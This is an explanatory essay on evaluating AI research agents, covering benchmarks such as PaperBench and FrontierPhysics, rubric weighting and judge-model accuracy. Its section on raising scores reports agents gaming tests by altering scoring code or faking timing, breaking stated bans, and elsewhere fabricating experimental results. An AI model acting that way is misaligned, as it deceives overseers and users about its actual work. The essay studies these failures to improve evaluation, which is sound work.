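Some agents did beat the developers on single tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google was building a general assistant, and the agent could spend all ten hours on one test. The comparison shows that an agent can optimize a narrow target with little computing power. That is useful, but it is a much smaller job than Google's.

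Scores also depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one, barely above the untrained models' score. Extra time helped less consistently than in RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit, and many agents finished long before their time ran out.

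These results date from March 2026, and later work has improved on them. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised scores by giving the agent's work more structure. One arranges alternative ways of preparing data in a tree, and another makes the agent follow explicit steps for planning, training and evaluation. *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses the same 28 combinations to compare such systems with general-purpose agents that run newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Since a new harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, a higher score on PostTrainBench doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying model is better at research.

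### Raising the score without solving the problem

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that raised their scores by altering the scoring code, finding the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, or tampering with the timing so that a program appeared to finish almost instantly. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3. On one RE-Bench problem, o3 eventually gamed the scoring in every run.

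Such behaviour occurred in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's larger set of mostly software tasks, and was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30% there. METR suggests that the agents' access to the full scoring code made it easier to exploit and may have given them the idea. The RE-Bench problems were also harder and used a different harness, so the cause is uncertain.

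Clearer instructions did not help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reward hacking rate of 80% on one problem with the original instructions, and 95% when the instructions asked for methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs per version, the increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a decrease. o3 had not simply misunderstood the user either, since it answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one of its plans matched the user's intention.

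METR checked the runs for exploits and removed the successful ones from its reported results. RE-Bench scores have no upper limit, so exploits can show up as implausibly high scores. METR read the logs of runs with such scores, then read every other run on the affected problems. On HCAST, where a cheating run and an honest success can both score 1, METR used a language model to flag suspicious runs for people to review. When it tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs of an older model, each missed cases that the other caught, so some exploits probably remain in published scores. Even one can greatly inflate a result when the evaluator takes the best of 16 attempts.

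Evaluators can also give a low score to runs in which the agent cheated, instead of removing them. In PostTrainBench, a judge model checks for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or submitting somebody else's finished model, and a flagged run receives the base model's score. Suppose an agent cheats in three of ten runs and averages 0.40 in the other seven. Removing the three runs gives an average of 0.40, while scoring them as 0 gives 0.28. The higher figure is a fair estimate of the agent's ability only if it would have done as well in those three runs without cheating as it did in the other seven.

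There is some evidence that it would not. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged a ban on generating training data with an outside model, then broke it after hours of failed training. Another agent, running Kimi K2.5, submitted a ready-made model after its own attempts had produced unusable results. But failed training doesn't explain every violation, since Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations, with 12 flags in 84 runs. The lower figure is more useful to a user who wants to know what to expect from an agent, provided the judge model is accurate. An evaluator can also publish both figures and the number of flagged runs.

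Neither method repairs the scoring program. METR suggests fixing each loophole once someone finds it, and warns against training models to avoid detected exploits, because the models may learn to hide their exploits instead.

### A published number as the target

Even when nobody tampers with the scoring, a published result can be a poor reference value. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to reproduce a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every run confirmed the main finding, that stars poor in heavy elements are concentrated towards the centre. But the agents could not reproduce the study's figure for how widely these stars are spread, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years). They also could not recover the study's sample, because the stated selection rule gave nearly 30,000 stars, while the original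 analysis used 18,000 to 20,000.

Wang and colleagues then identified three choices that the published method left open: which stars to include (three options), whether to exclude the region near the plane of the galaxy (two), and whether to correct a small known error in the satellite's distance measurements (two). This gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses, which they fixed in advance without using the published figure as a target. All twelve ran successfully and gave results between 2.16 and 3.53 kiloparsecs, with only one at about 2.70.

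A strict verifier based on the published figure would therefore pass one analysis and fail eleven. An agent could pass by luck, or by adjusting its choices until the number matched, without understanding why those choices were right. A verifier that accepted the full range would be too lenient, because it would pass analyses that ignored the measurement error.

The twelve analyses are not equally defensible, though. The satellite measures distance through parallax, a tiny apparent shift in a star's position, and the original paper gives the correction as 0.02 milliarcseconds. The parallax at the distance of the galactic centre is about 0.12 milliarcseconds, so an astronomer would have good reason to regard the six uncorrected analyses as mistaken. The agents had read the correction's value but did not apply it to the calculation until the twelve results showed how much it mattered.

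This differs from tacit knowledge, which *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) defines as decisions that a reader cannot determine from the paper alone but can recover from related code, running the analysis, or the habits of the field. The rule that reduced 30,000 stars to 20,000 may be tacit knowledge. An agent that fails to guess such a rule has not necessarily reasoned badly, but one that overlooks a correction stated in the paper has missed something it could have worked out.

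Wang and colleagues also examined thirteen astronomy papers in *Nature* and judged that eleven left unspecified at least one choice needed to get from the public data to the reported number. This figure is less certain than the twelve-way comparison, since the classification involved judgement and some of the problems they listed may come from errors in extracting the papers' text. Their own paper is also hard to reproduce because it leaves the model names, the number of runs and the data link blank.

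An evaluator who wants to use a published value can run the reasonable analyses before setting a tolerance. If the results disagree as widely as these did, she can follow the FrontierPhysics rule for instructions. In the Milky Way task, she would supply the exact list of stars and the region of sky, but leave the agent to notice that it needs the parallax correction.

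## Rubrics and partial credit

An agent that misses the published value in the Milky Way task may still have chosen sensible stars, written correct code and run the right calculations. A verifier that checks only the final number gives it no credit for this work. A rubric can give partial credit, but the evaluator must then decide how much credit each piece of work earns and which mistakes should fail the whole submission.

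### PaperBench, from the leaves to the root

PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a major 2024 conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it doesn't see the rubric and may not use the authors' code. It must submit its own code with a script that runs everything. The evaluators run the script on a fresh machine so they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

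*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes each rubric as a tree. The root requires that the agent has reproduced the paper. The branches below it cover the paper's main contributions, and each divides into smaller requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check one in under 15 minutes. The grader scores only these smallest requirements, the leaves, each as 0 or 1. In the rubric for a reinforcement learning paper, for example, one path leads from the root through the methods, the model's architecture and one of its networks to a leaf that requires the code to sort each reward into one of 32 numbered bins.

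Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected it. This took several weeks per paper, and OpenAI had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. The finished rubrics have 8,316 leaves of three types:

- 3,674 code items, which ask whether the code appears to implement something correctly;
- 4,076 execution items, which ask whether the script actually ran a particular step;
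- 566 result items, which ask whether the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

A submission that matches every result has replicated the paper, but if the rubric had only result items, an agent could do most of the work correctly and still score zero. Code items alone would not be enough either, because a grader can rarely tell whether code works just by reading it.

Every item also has a weight, which reflects its importance relative to the other items under the same parent. The parent's score is the weighted average of the scores of all the items directly under it, Σ*ws* / Σ*w*, where *w* is an item's weight and *s* is its score. The evaluator repeats this calculation up to the root. If a leaf has 1 of the 4 units of weight under its parent, and the parent has 3 of the 8 units under the root, the leaf determines 1/4 × 3/8, or about 9%, of the paper's score.

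The number of leaves is therefore a poor guide to their influence. The longest rubric has 1,963 leaves and the shortest has 69, but both papers count equally in the benchmark's average, so a typical leaf in the shortest rubric is worth about 28 times as much as one in the longest. Starace and colleagues suggest that having only 20 papers is less limiting than it sounds, because the agents face thousands of separate requirements. This is only partly convincing, since the requirements for one paper depend on each other. For instance, an agent that submits no script gets no credit for any execution or result item.

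### What agents and people scored

In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, while the other four models stayed below 10%. Most of the models stopped early, so OpenAI also tried a harness that kept the agent working until its time ran out and told it to proceed in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. The agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes of the 12 hours allowed, which suggests that few of them carried out the papers' experiments in full.

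OpenAI also recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because OpenAI took their best of three attempts at each paper but averaged o1's runs.

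These scores date from April 2025, and the models are now several generations old, but the human result is still useful for interpreting the scale. Skilled people with two days per paper earned well under half the credit, and Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to earn all of it, because such code is often incomplete or buggy. A score of 40% on PaperBench may therefore reflect good work.

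A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code items and doesn't run the submission. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, and its scores there were only weakly correlated with its scores on the full benchmark (0.48). *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a subset of Code-Dev and stops each agent after an hour. Scores from Code-Dev and this subset are not comparable with those from the full benchmark, because both give credit for code that might not work.

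### Two submissions with the same score

Suppose a paper reports two equally important experiments, and the rubric has three branches: code (weight 1), experiments (weight 1) and matching results (weight 2). Submission A contains plausible code for both experiments and runs both, but neither result matches the paper. Submission B completes the first experiment and matches its result, but never starts the second.

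| Submission | Code | Experiments | Results | Score with weights 1, 1, 2 | Score with equal weights | Some credit on results required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Fail |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Pass |

With the original weights, A scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 and B scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.5)/4, so they tie. Lowering the weight for results below 2 puts A ahead, and raising it above 2 puts B ahead. If the evaluator requires some credit on results to pass, A fails whatever the weights are.

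A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the agent has done half the work or has an even chance of succeeding next time. Agent A might need only one small correction to match both results, or its whole approach might be wrong. Agent B has produced one usable result. Readers need the three branch scores to know what the agents can do, and the evaluator can easily publish these with the total.

Partial scores are more useful than pass-or-fail scores for tracking progress. If an agent's old version scores 0.2 on a rubric and its new version scores 0.5, the new version has met requirements that the old one did not. A pass-or-fail score might have been zero for both.

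### Cut-offs and levels of credit

An evaluator can turn a partial score into a pass or a fail by setting a threshold. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 research questions in physics, chemistry and biology, each of which should take a specialist at least three to five hours. A judge model grades the written explanations and derivations on a 10-point rubric, and an answer passes if it earns at least 7 points. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for the best result among the models tested, at 25%.

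The success rate on FrontierScience-Research is the share of answers that reached the threshold, and it is a poor guide to the average number of points. An agent that earned 6.5 points on every question would have a success rate of 0%. Another that earned 7 points on a quarter of the questions and nothing on the rest would have a success rate of 25%, although it averaged 1.75 points. The second agent would score higher than the first on this benchmark but far lower on one that reported average credit.

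A threshold also lets strengths make up for any weakness. In one physics question about waves in a plasma, the condition under which the waves become unstable is worth 1.5 points out of 10. An answer that gets only this wrong scores 8.5 and counts as a success. The threshold doesn't take into account how much the instability matters to the project, which should decide whether the answer succeeds.

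OpenAI calibrated the questions so that 7 or 8 points would correspond to a successful solution, but it has no human baseline. It also discarded or rewrote questions on which its own internal models scored highly, so the 25% figure partly reflects how OpenAI selected the questions and probably understates its models' performance relative to others.

A second choice is how much credit a single item can earn. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 101 requests for reports, like those people give to web-searching agents. Experts wrote 2,593 rubric items for these requests, with weights from −5 to 5. Negative weights apply to faults such as factual errors or irrelevant digressions. The judge model marks each item as satisfied (1), partly satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0), and the score is the weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights.

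Suppose a rubric has two desirable items with weights 5 and 3 and one fault with weight −4. A report that fully satisfies the first item, partly satisfies the second for half credit, and commits the fault scores (5 + 1.5 − 4)/8 = 0.31, compared with 0.81 without the fault.

Sharma and colleagues also graded the same reports on a two-level scale, which counted partly satisfied items as not satisfied:

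| Agent | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The change of scale lowered the score of every one of these 2025 systems by 6 to 8 points but left their order unchanged. It had a larger effect on how well judge models agreed with experts. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with two grading levels, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three.

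Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because judges are less likely to agree by chance with three options than with two. If the categories were equally common, a judge guessing at random would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Relative to these baselines, the judges did almost equally well on both scales. An evaluator with a large rubric loses little by using two levels, since many small items already provide partial credit. With only five or six items, a middle level may be worth the extra disagreement.

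The wording of rubric items also affects agreement. Adding a few concrete examples to each item raised agreement by 1 to 3 percentage points on the two-level scale. Having a language model expand the experts' wording lowered it by about 20 points. Similarly, OpenAI found with PaperBench that models summarized papers well but could not write reliable rubrics on their own.

In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues call items with weights of 4 or 5 mandatory and describe a report that lacks one as fundamentally flawed. But the scoring doesn't require a report to meet every mandatory item. If a rubric has one mandatory item with weight 5 and five optional ones with weight 3, a report that misses only the mandatory item scores 15/20, or 75%. They warn that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound report that lacks polish.

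### FrontierPhysics puts correctness first

FrontierPhysics avoids this problem by checking the essentials before it awards any points. The agent must submit both numerical results and a paper. A verifier checks the numbers, and a judge model checks the paper, the code and the log against the task author's rubric, which contains necessary conditions and quality items. Each quality item receives 0, 1 or 2 points. If *w* is a quality item's weight, from 1 to 10, and *s* is its points, the final score is

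100 × Σ*ws* / (2Σ*w*), if the numbers pass the verifier and the agent meets every necessary condition;

0 otherwise.

In the strontium task, the verifier checks the critical detuning and several other numbers. One necessary condition concerns the type of phase transition, and another the basics of simulating such atoms. The quality items include model construction (weight 8), extrapolation to long chains (8), synthesis of information (5) and choice of references (2). If these four were the only quality items, an agent that earned 1, 2, 1 and 2 points on them would score 100 × (8 + 16 + 5 + 4)/46 = 72. But if its critical detuning were outside the tolerance, it would score 0.

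You and colleagues tested 22 models in 26 configurations, because they ran four of the models at two levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration attempted all 56 tasks three times, with a limit of ten hours per run. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of its 168 runs. A selection of the results, in per cent:

| Agent | Runs that pass the verifier | Runs that also meet every necessary condition | Average final score |
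|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (highest effort) | 39.3 | 23.2 | 21.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28.6 | 14.3 | 12.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0 | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The difference between Opus 5.5 and Astra is small enough to be chance, but the necessary conditions had a large effect. Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 77 runs but failed a necessary condition in 31 of them. Gemini 4 Argon got the numbers right in 53 runs and failed a necessary condition in 39 of them. Argon would rank above GPT-6.1 Terra on the verifier alone, but Terra passed far more runs overall. Runs evidently often gave correct numbers with a poor account of where they came from, and a benchmark with only a verifier would have counted all of these runs as successes.

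The quality items made much less difference. Dividing the average score by the pass rate gives about 95 of 100 points for Opus 5.5's passing runs and about 94 for Astra's, so the quality score adds little information about the strongest agents once a run has passed.

The quality items would have been misleading without the conditions that preceded them. In the first round of grading, Astra (at its second-highest effort) passed only 25 of its 168 runs and Opus 5.5 passed 37 of 166, yet across all their runs they averaged 83.4% and 83.6% on the quality items. An ordinary weighted rubric built from those items would have rated both agents as good and almost equal. Agents can write an organized paper with plausible references whether or not their result is correct.

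The disadvantage is that an agent that omits one required comparison scores 0, the same as one that produces nothing. You et al. treat a zero as a sign that the work is not publishable, which is reasonable, but it doesn't show a developer how far off the agent was. Readers can find that out from the verifier results, necessary conditions and ungated quality scores, which You et al. publish for each task.

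### Why Astra's runs failed

The contributors and organizers who searched Astra's logs for wrongly failed runs also recorded why each of the 143 failures happened. Many had more than one cause. The most common was a lack of rigorous reasoning, which affected 48% of the failures. Agents often checked a result with a method that relied on the same mistaken assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake. In a cosmology task, the agents wrote a program to measure a characteristic spacing between galaxies, but it always returned a precise value, even for data that contained no such pattern.

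In a task on how polymers scatter radiation, the agents kept an incorrect rule about a sign and adjusted other parameters to compensate. They then claimed to have validated the model, although their appendix described the unresolved problem.

Poor physical intuition appeared in 34% of the failures. In a task on soldering electronic components, the agents' fault predictions barely changed under plainly risky conditions. In another, on controlling quantum bits, the agents recognized that the last third of their results was noisy but submitted it without smoothing. Problems with the literature appeared in 27% of the failures, slightly more than the failures to follow instructions described earlier.

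Wrong physics was less common, occurring in about one in six failed runs by a count of the published labels. You et al. infer that the strongest agents are limited mainly by reasoning and judgement, and less by knowledge and programming. The examples support this, but the labels come largely from the people who designed the tasks. For instance, "Problems with the literature" includes failing to find papers that the task's author considered important, and someone else might have chosen different papers. The analysis also covers only Astra working as a single agent. Opus 5.5 may fail for other reasons, and its logs are harder to read by hand because it delegates work to helper agents.

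### Overlapping items

Rubrics can count the same mistake several times. In PaperBench, an error in the code for an experiment can make the agent fail a code item, an execution item and a result item. The designers intended some of this, since the code and execution items give credit for progress toward the result. But if three branches of the rubric need the same trained model, an agent that fails to train it loses credit in all three, which gives the training step far more weight than the designers chose.

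The tree structure limits how much extra items can distort the score. Adding ten execution items under one parent divides that parent's weight among them without increasing it. In a flat list such as ResearchRubrics, two items on the same point double its weight.

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that PaperBench handles dependencies only roughly. Later items in a branch depend on earlier ones, but the rubric doesn't specify which ones. They suggest adding a dependency graph, so that an evaluator could separate the first error from its consequences and report, for example, one failed step instead of twelve.

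When necessary conditions overlap, failing two for the same mistake is no worse than failing one, because the score is zero either way. But each extra condition gives the grader another chance to fail good work. If a task has six conditions and the grader wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, independently, then about 11% of perfect submissions will fail (1 − 0.98^6). Evaluators should therefore keep the list of necessary conditions short.

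### Arbitrary weights

Another objection is that nobody can justify giving one item a weight of 3 and another a weight of 2. Starace and colleagues concede that many other versions of their rubrics would be equally valid. They respond that an author of the paper helped decide what mattered, and that the weights represent importance, not difficulty. The weights are therefore informed, but a different author might have chosen others.

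Changing the weights, as long as they stay positive, can reverse the order of two submissions only if each is better than the other on at least one item, as with A and B above. An evaluator can check whether the ranking of agents depends on the weights by recalculating the results with several reasonable sets. If the ranking changes, she should say so and not rely on it.

The weights in FrontierPhysics barely affect scores, because they apply only to runs that have already passed, and those runs score close to the maximum anyway. Its designers still had to decide which items were necessary conditions, and that decision affects scores more than any weight from 1 to 10, but it is easier to defend. A physicist can argue that a paper is worthless if it misidentifies the type of phase transition, whereas few people could explain why a good extrapolation should count exactly four times as much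 as good references.

### Expected methods and better ones

The most serious objection to rubrics is that people write them with a particular solution in mind, so an agent that finds a better solution may lose points.

This is mostly harmless in PaperBench, because the agent's job is to replicate the paper and using a different method would fail to do that. The objection has more force when the agent is supposed to choose its own approach. ResearchRubrics, for instance, includes many items on points that the request doesn't mention but a well-informed reader would expect. The people who wrote these items were skilled at designing tasks and familiar with the topics, but they weren't necessarily specialists, and a specialist might have expected something else.

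A FrontierPhysics task on layered crystals shows how hard it can be to judge such cases. Astra passed every numerical test in all three runs, but two runs failed overall. The instructions asked for a method that would apply more generally, and the agents had mostly reached the answer through a symmetry argument that was too specialized. Their argument was shorter, and somebody interested only in this crystal might have preferred it. The failures still seem fair because the instructions stated the requirement, but they would have been unfair if it had appeared only in the rubric.

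You et al. tested their rubrics on the task authors' own papers and manuscripts, which were available for 33 tasks. These scored an average of 96.2% on the quality items that applied to them. This result offers some reassurance that the rubrics don't contain basic errors, but it gives little evidence of how they treat original approaches, because the same person wrote both the rubric and the paper. Grading work by physicists who had solved the problem another way would be more informative.

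Even so, the test found some problems. Of the 20 manuscripts to which at least one necessary condition applied, three failed one. One of the three belonged to a task on trapping atoms with patterns of light, where the reviewers decided that all three of Astra's failed runs should have passed. An author can find overly strict conditions with little effort by grading her own paper before any agent attempts the task.

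Designers can also reduce the problem by checking results instead of steps. In the strontium task, the verifier requires the correct critical detuning, but it also checks the factor by which the agent rescales its measurements between chains of 7 and 11 atoms. An agent that located the transition by another sound method would not need this factor but would still have to supply it to pass. If the aim is to test whether agents can solve the problem, the detuning should be a necessary condition and the factor at most a quality item.

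## Automated graders and their errors

Grading by rubric takes a lot of work. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues found that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one replication attempt, whereas a judge model does it for about $66. Many of the benchmarks described so far therefore rely on judge models, and a judge's mistakes directly affect the agents' scores.

### One item, from reading to verdict

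One PaperBench paper is about forecasting which examples a language model will forget after an update. One result item in its rubric covers an experiment where the researchers removed a component of their forecasting method. A submission passes this item only if its recorded scores show that removing the component made the forecasts worse on average in every setup.

The evaluators first run the agent's script on a fresh machine. The judge model then receives the paper, the whole rubric, the text of this item and part of the submission. For a result item, that part is the documentation, the script, its log and any files it created or changed. For a code item, the judge gets the source code instead of the log and the results. A submission is often too long to read at once, so the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. It must then find the scores with and without the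 component, compare them for each setup, and return 1 or 0. It repeats this for every leaf of the rubric, about 400 times for an average paper.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The top ten files may not include the one with the scores. The judge may overlook a missing setup or trust a claim in the documentation that the results don't support. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than an expert and can give the same submission different grades on different runs. They also call for tests with submissions designed to fool it.

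### Faults that only the code and logs reveal

Suppose that in the project on duplicate documents, the agent's paper reports an average over five random starting points, but the agent trained each model only once. Its code made up the other four values by adding small random changes to the first. The experiment would look careful to a judge that reads only the paper, but a judge that is itself an agent could search the log and find only one training run per model.

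FrontierPhysics uses an agent as its judge because many rubric items, such as those on invented results or the literature search, require evidence that the paper being graded doesn't contain (You et al.). After each run, the evaluators copy the paper, code, log and verifier results into a separate sandbox, where GPT-5.6 Sol opens whatever files it needs.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also gives its judge the code and logs. In this benchmark, agents write follow-up papers on unpublished research directions proposed by scientists. The judge found a mismatch between the paper and the code in 90 of 135 submissions. This was the most common integrity fault, and it can't be detected from the paper alone.

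### MLR-Bench: good writing, bad experiments

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on open-ended machine-learning research. Its 201 tasks are based on the overviews and topic lists of workshops at three major conferences. The agent must think of an idea that fits the workshop, develop it into a proposal, run the experiments and write a paper.

The evaluators can grade the finished paper or each stage separately. When they grade a stage separately, all the models start from the same material, which the evaluators pick from the results of the stage before, so a model's weak ideas don't lower its score for proposals. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, give scores out of 10, and the result is their average. Each stage has its own rubric. For example, the judges rate ideas for novelty and feasibility, and experiments for soundness and completeness. For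 experiments, they also examine the log.

| Stage | Tasks | Tested | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 201 | Six models | 7.7 to 8.1 |
| Proposal | 201 | Six models | 7.5 to 8.2 |
| Experiments | 10 | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent | No higher than 7.0 from either judge |
| Paper | 10 | Three models | 5.9 to 6.6 |

Only the first two stages used all 201 tasks. Chen and colleagues chose ten tasks by hand for the experiments to keep the work manageable, and used the same ten for the papers and for the tests of whole projects.

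Coding agents reportedly produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of cases. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a 2026 survey, specifies that this means eight of ten Claude Code tasks, in which the results came from synthetic or placeholder data that nobody had verified. Typically, an experiment failed to run and the agent supplied plausible numbers. With only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The agent also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

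Most of the papers must have relied on the invalid experiments, yet the best model's papers averaged 8.1 for clarity and 6.6 overall. The judges' scores partly reflected the problem, since the same papers averaged only 6.1 for soundness. But when a score averages several qualities, good writing can offset fabricated data. If valid data had been a necessary condition for passing, the papers that relied on those experiments would have failed.

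Chen and colleagues also asked ten machine-learning experts who had reviewed for leading conferences to score the agents' work. A judge model's score differed from an expert's by about as much as two experts' scores differed from each other. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable evaluation tool. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) objects that the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that judges and experts are equivalent. A small study can easily miss a real difference. To show equivalence, the evaluators would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule it out. Expert reviewers also often disagree, so matching their level of agreement may not be very difficult.

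### Checking a judge item by item

A more exact test compares the judge's verdict on each rubric item with an expert's. *Precision* is the share of items the judge passed that the expert also passed, and low precision means the judge is too lenient. *Recall* is the share of items the expert passed that the judge also passed, and low recall means the judge is too strict. SciConBench uses F1, which combines the two.

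For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues made partial replications of five papers, some from scratch and some by altering the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and several judge models then graded the same leaves.

| Judge model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | $120 |
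| o1-mini | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | $830 |

They chose o3-mini, which was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. All these models are now old, but the test remains a good template.

o3-mini agreed with the human graders on 83% of items, so it got about one in six wrong. Its precision and recall were equal, which implies that it wrongly passed about as many items as it wrongly failed. On submissions like these, the errors would largely cancel out in a total score. They would not cancel out on a very poor submission, which offers many items to pass wrongly and few to fail wrongly.

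Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If experts fail 90% of the items, a judge that fails everything agrees with them 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level, so the judge that fails everything has a kappa of 0.

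### Does a judge favour its own family?

GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the main results in FrontierPhysics, including those of other OpenAI models. To see how much the choice of judge mattered, You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade the first round of runs by two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 itself. The judge can only change the outcome of runs that pass the verifier. For the 67 such runs by Opus 5.5, the verdicts were:

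| | Opus 5.5 as judge: pass | Opus 5.5 as judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol as judge: pass** | 36 | 1 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol as judge: fail** | 8 | 22 |

The judges agreed on 58 of the 67 runs (86.6%). Sol passed 37 and Opus passed 44. If each had assigned its passes at random, they would be expected to agree on 51.6% of the runs, so kappa is (0.866 − 0.516)/(1 − 0.516) = 0.72. On Astra's runs, they agreed on 48 of 53, with a kappa of 0.81. Sol passed 25 of those runs and Opus passed 26.

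Opus was therefore more lenient than Sol towards its own family's work but not towards Astra's. It also gave its own family's runs quality scores 4.1 points higher than Sol did, but scored Astra's runs only 0.7 points higher. The Opus agent had a higher pass rate than Astra under both judges, by 7 percentage points with Sol and 11 with Opus.

This is suggestive, but the pass-or-fail evidence is weak. Opus was the more lenient judge in eight of the nine disagreements over runs from its own model family and in three of the five over Astra's runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also can't show whether Opus was too lenient with a Claude model or Sol was too strict. Experts could settle this by grading the nine disputed runs without knowing which model produced them.

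MLR-Bench has a similar problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored experiments by Claude Code, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, clearly higher than Gemini did. Because Claude Code was the only agent at that stage, the results don't show whether the Claude judge scores all agents higher or only those that run on Claude models. Averaging the two judges' scores halves any such bias but doesn't remove it.

### The expert audit in FrontierPhysics

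The audit of Astra's runs, described earlier, traced only one of the nine runs wrongly marked as failures to an error by the judge. In that run, text recognition had dropped the minus sign from an energy value that the run had printed correctly. A better judge would not have prevented the other eight errors.

Errors on single items were more common. By a count of the published labels, about 25 other runs contained a verifier or judge error that didn't change the outcome. In a task on arranging a sample for measurement, for instance, the judge overlooked scans that the agent had carried out, but the agent also failed for another reason. The outcomes of these runs were less sensitive to error than the individual grades because a run that deserves to fail usually fails several checks.

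The audit probably understates the errors somewhat. The people who checked the runs had also written the rubrics and could see the judge's grades, which may have influenced them. Their main job was to explain failures, so they were more likely to notice good work the judge had failed than bad work it had passed.

### Agreement and consistency in *Into the Unknown*

Lee and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-6 Astra, against the scientists who had proposed the research directions. Each scientist read three follow-up papers by different agents, in random order and without the agents' names. Lee and colleagues then split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms, and counted how many the rubric covered and how often the judge's verdict on those agreed with the scientist's. Averaged over papers, the results were:

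| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the research direction? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer point out? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Does it approach your original paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The judge did best on what the rubric was meant to measure and worst on general scientific quality. One scientist complained that a paper on the forces between atoms summarized earlier work without showing how it had motivated the design of the new method. Two rubric items covered this point, and the judge passed both with high confidence. It listed the earlier methods in the paper, but the scientist had not disputed that the paper discussed them.

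The test for the first question starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it shows whether the judge detects faults that experts notice, but not how often it fails work that experts would accept. The perfect result is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a judge that failed every item would also match every criticism.

This comparison also doesn't separate integrity items, such as whether the paper's numbers match the logs, from items on the research direction, which cover the scientific conditions and the required files. Lee and colleagues separate them in a consistency test, in which two judges each graded the same 52 submissions four times. The figures below are the percentages of cases in which all four of a judge's gradings agreed, so they don't measure agreement with experts.

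| Verdict | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One integrity item | 87.6 | 92.7 |
| One item on the research direction | 89.7 | 94.9 |
| Whether a submission passes every integrity item | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Overall grade of a submission | 86.5 | 57.7 |

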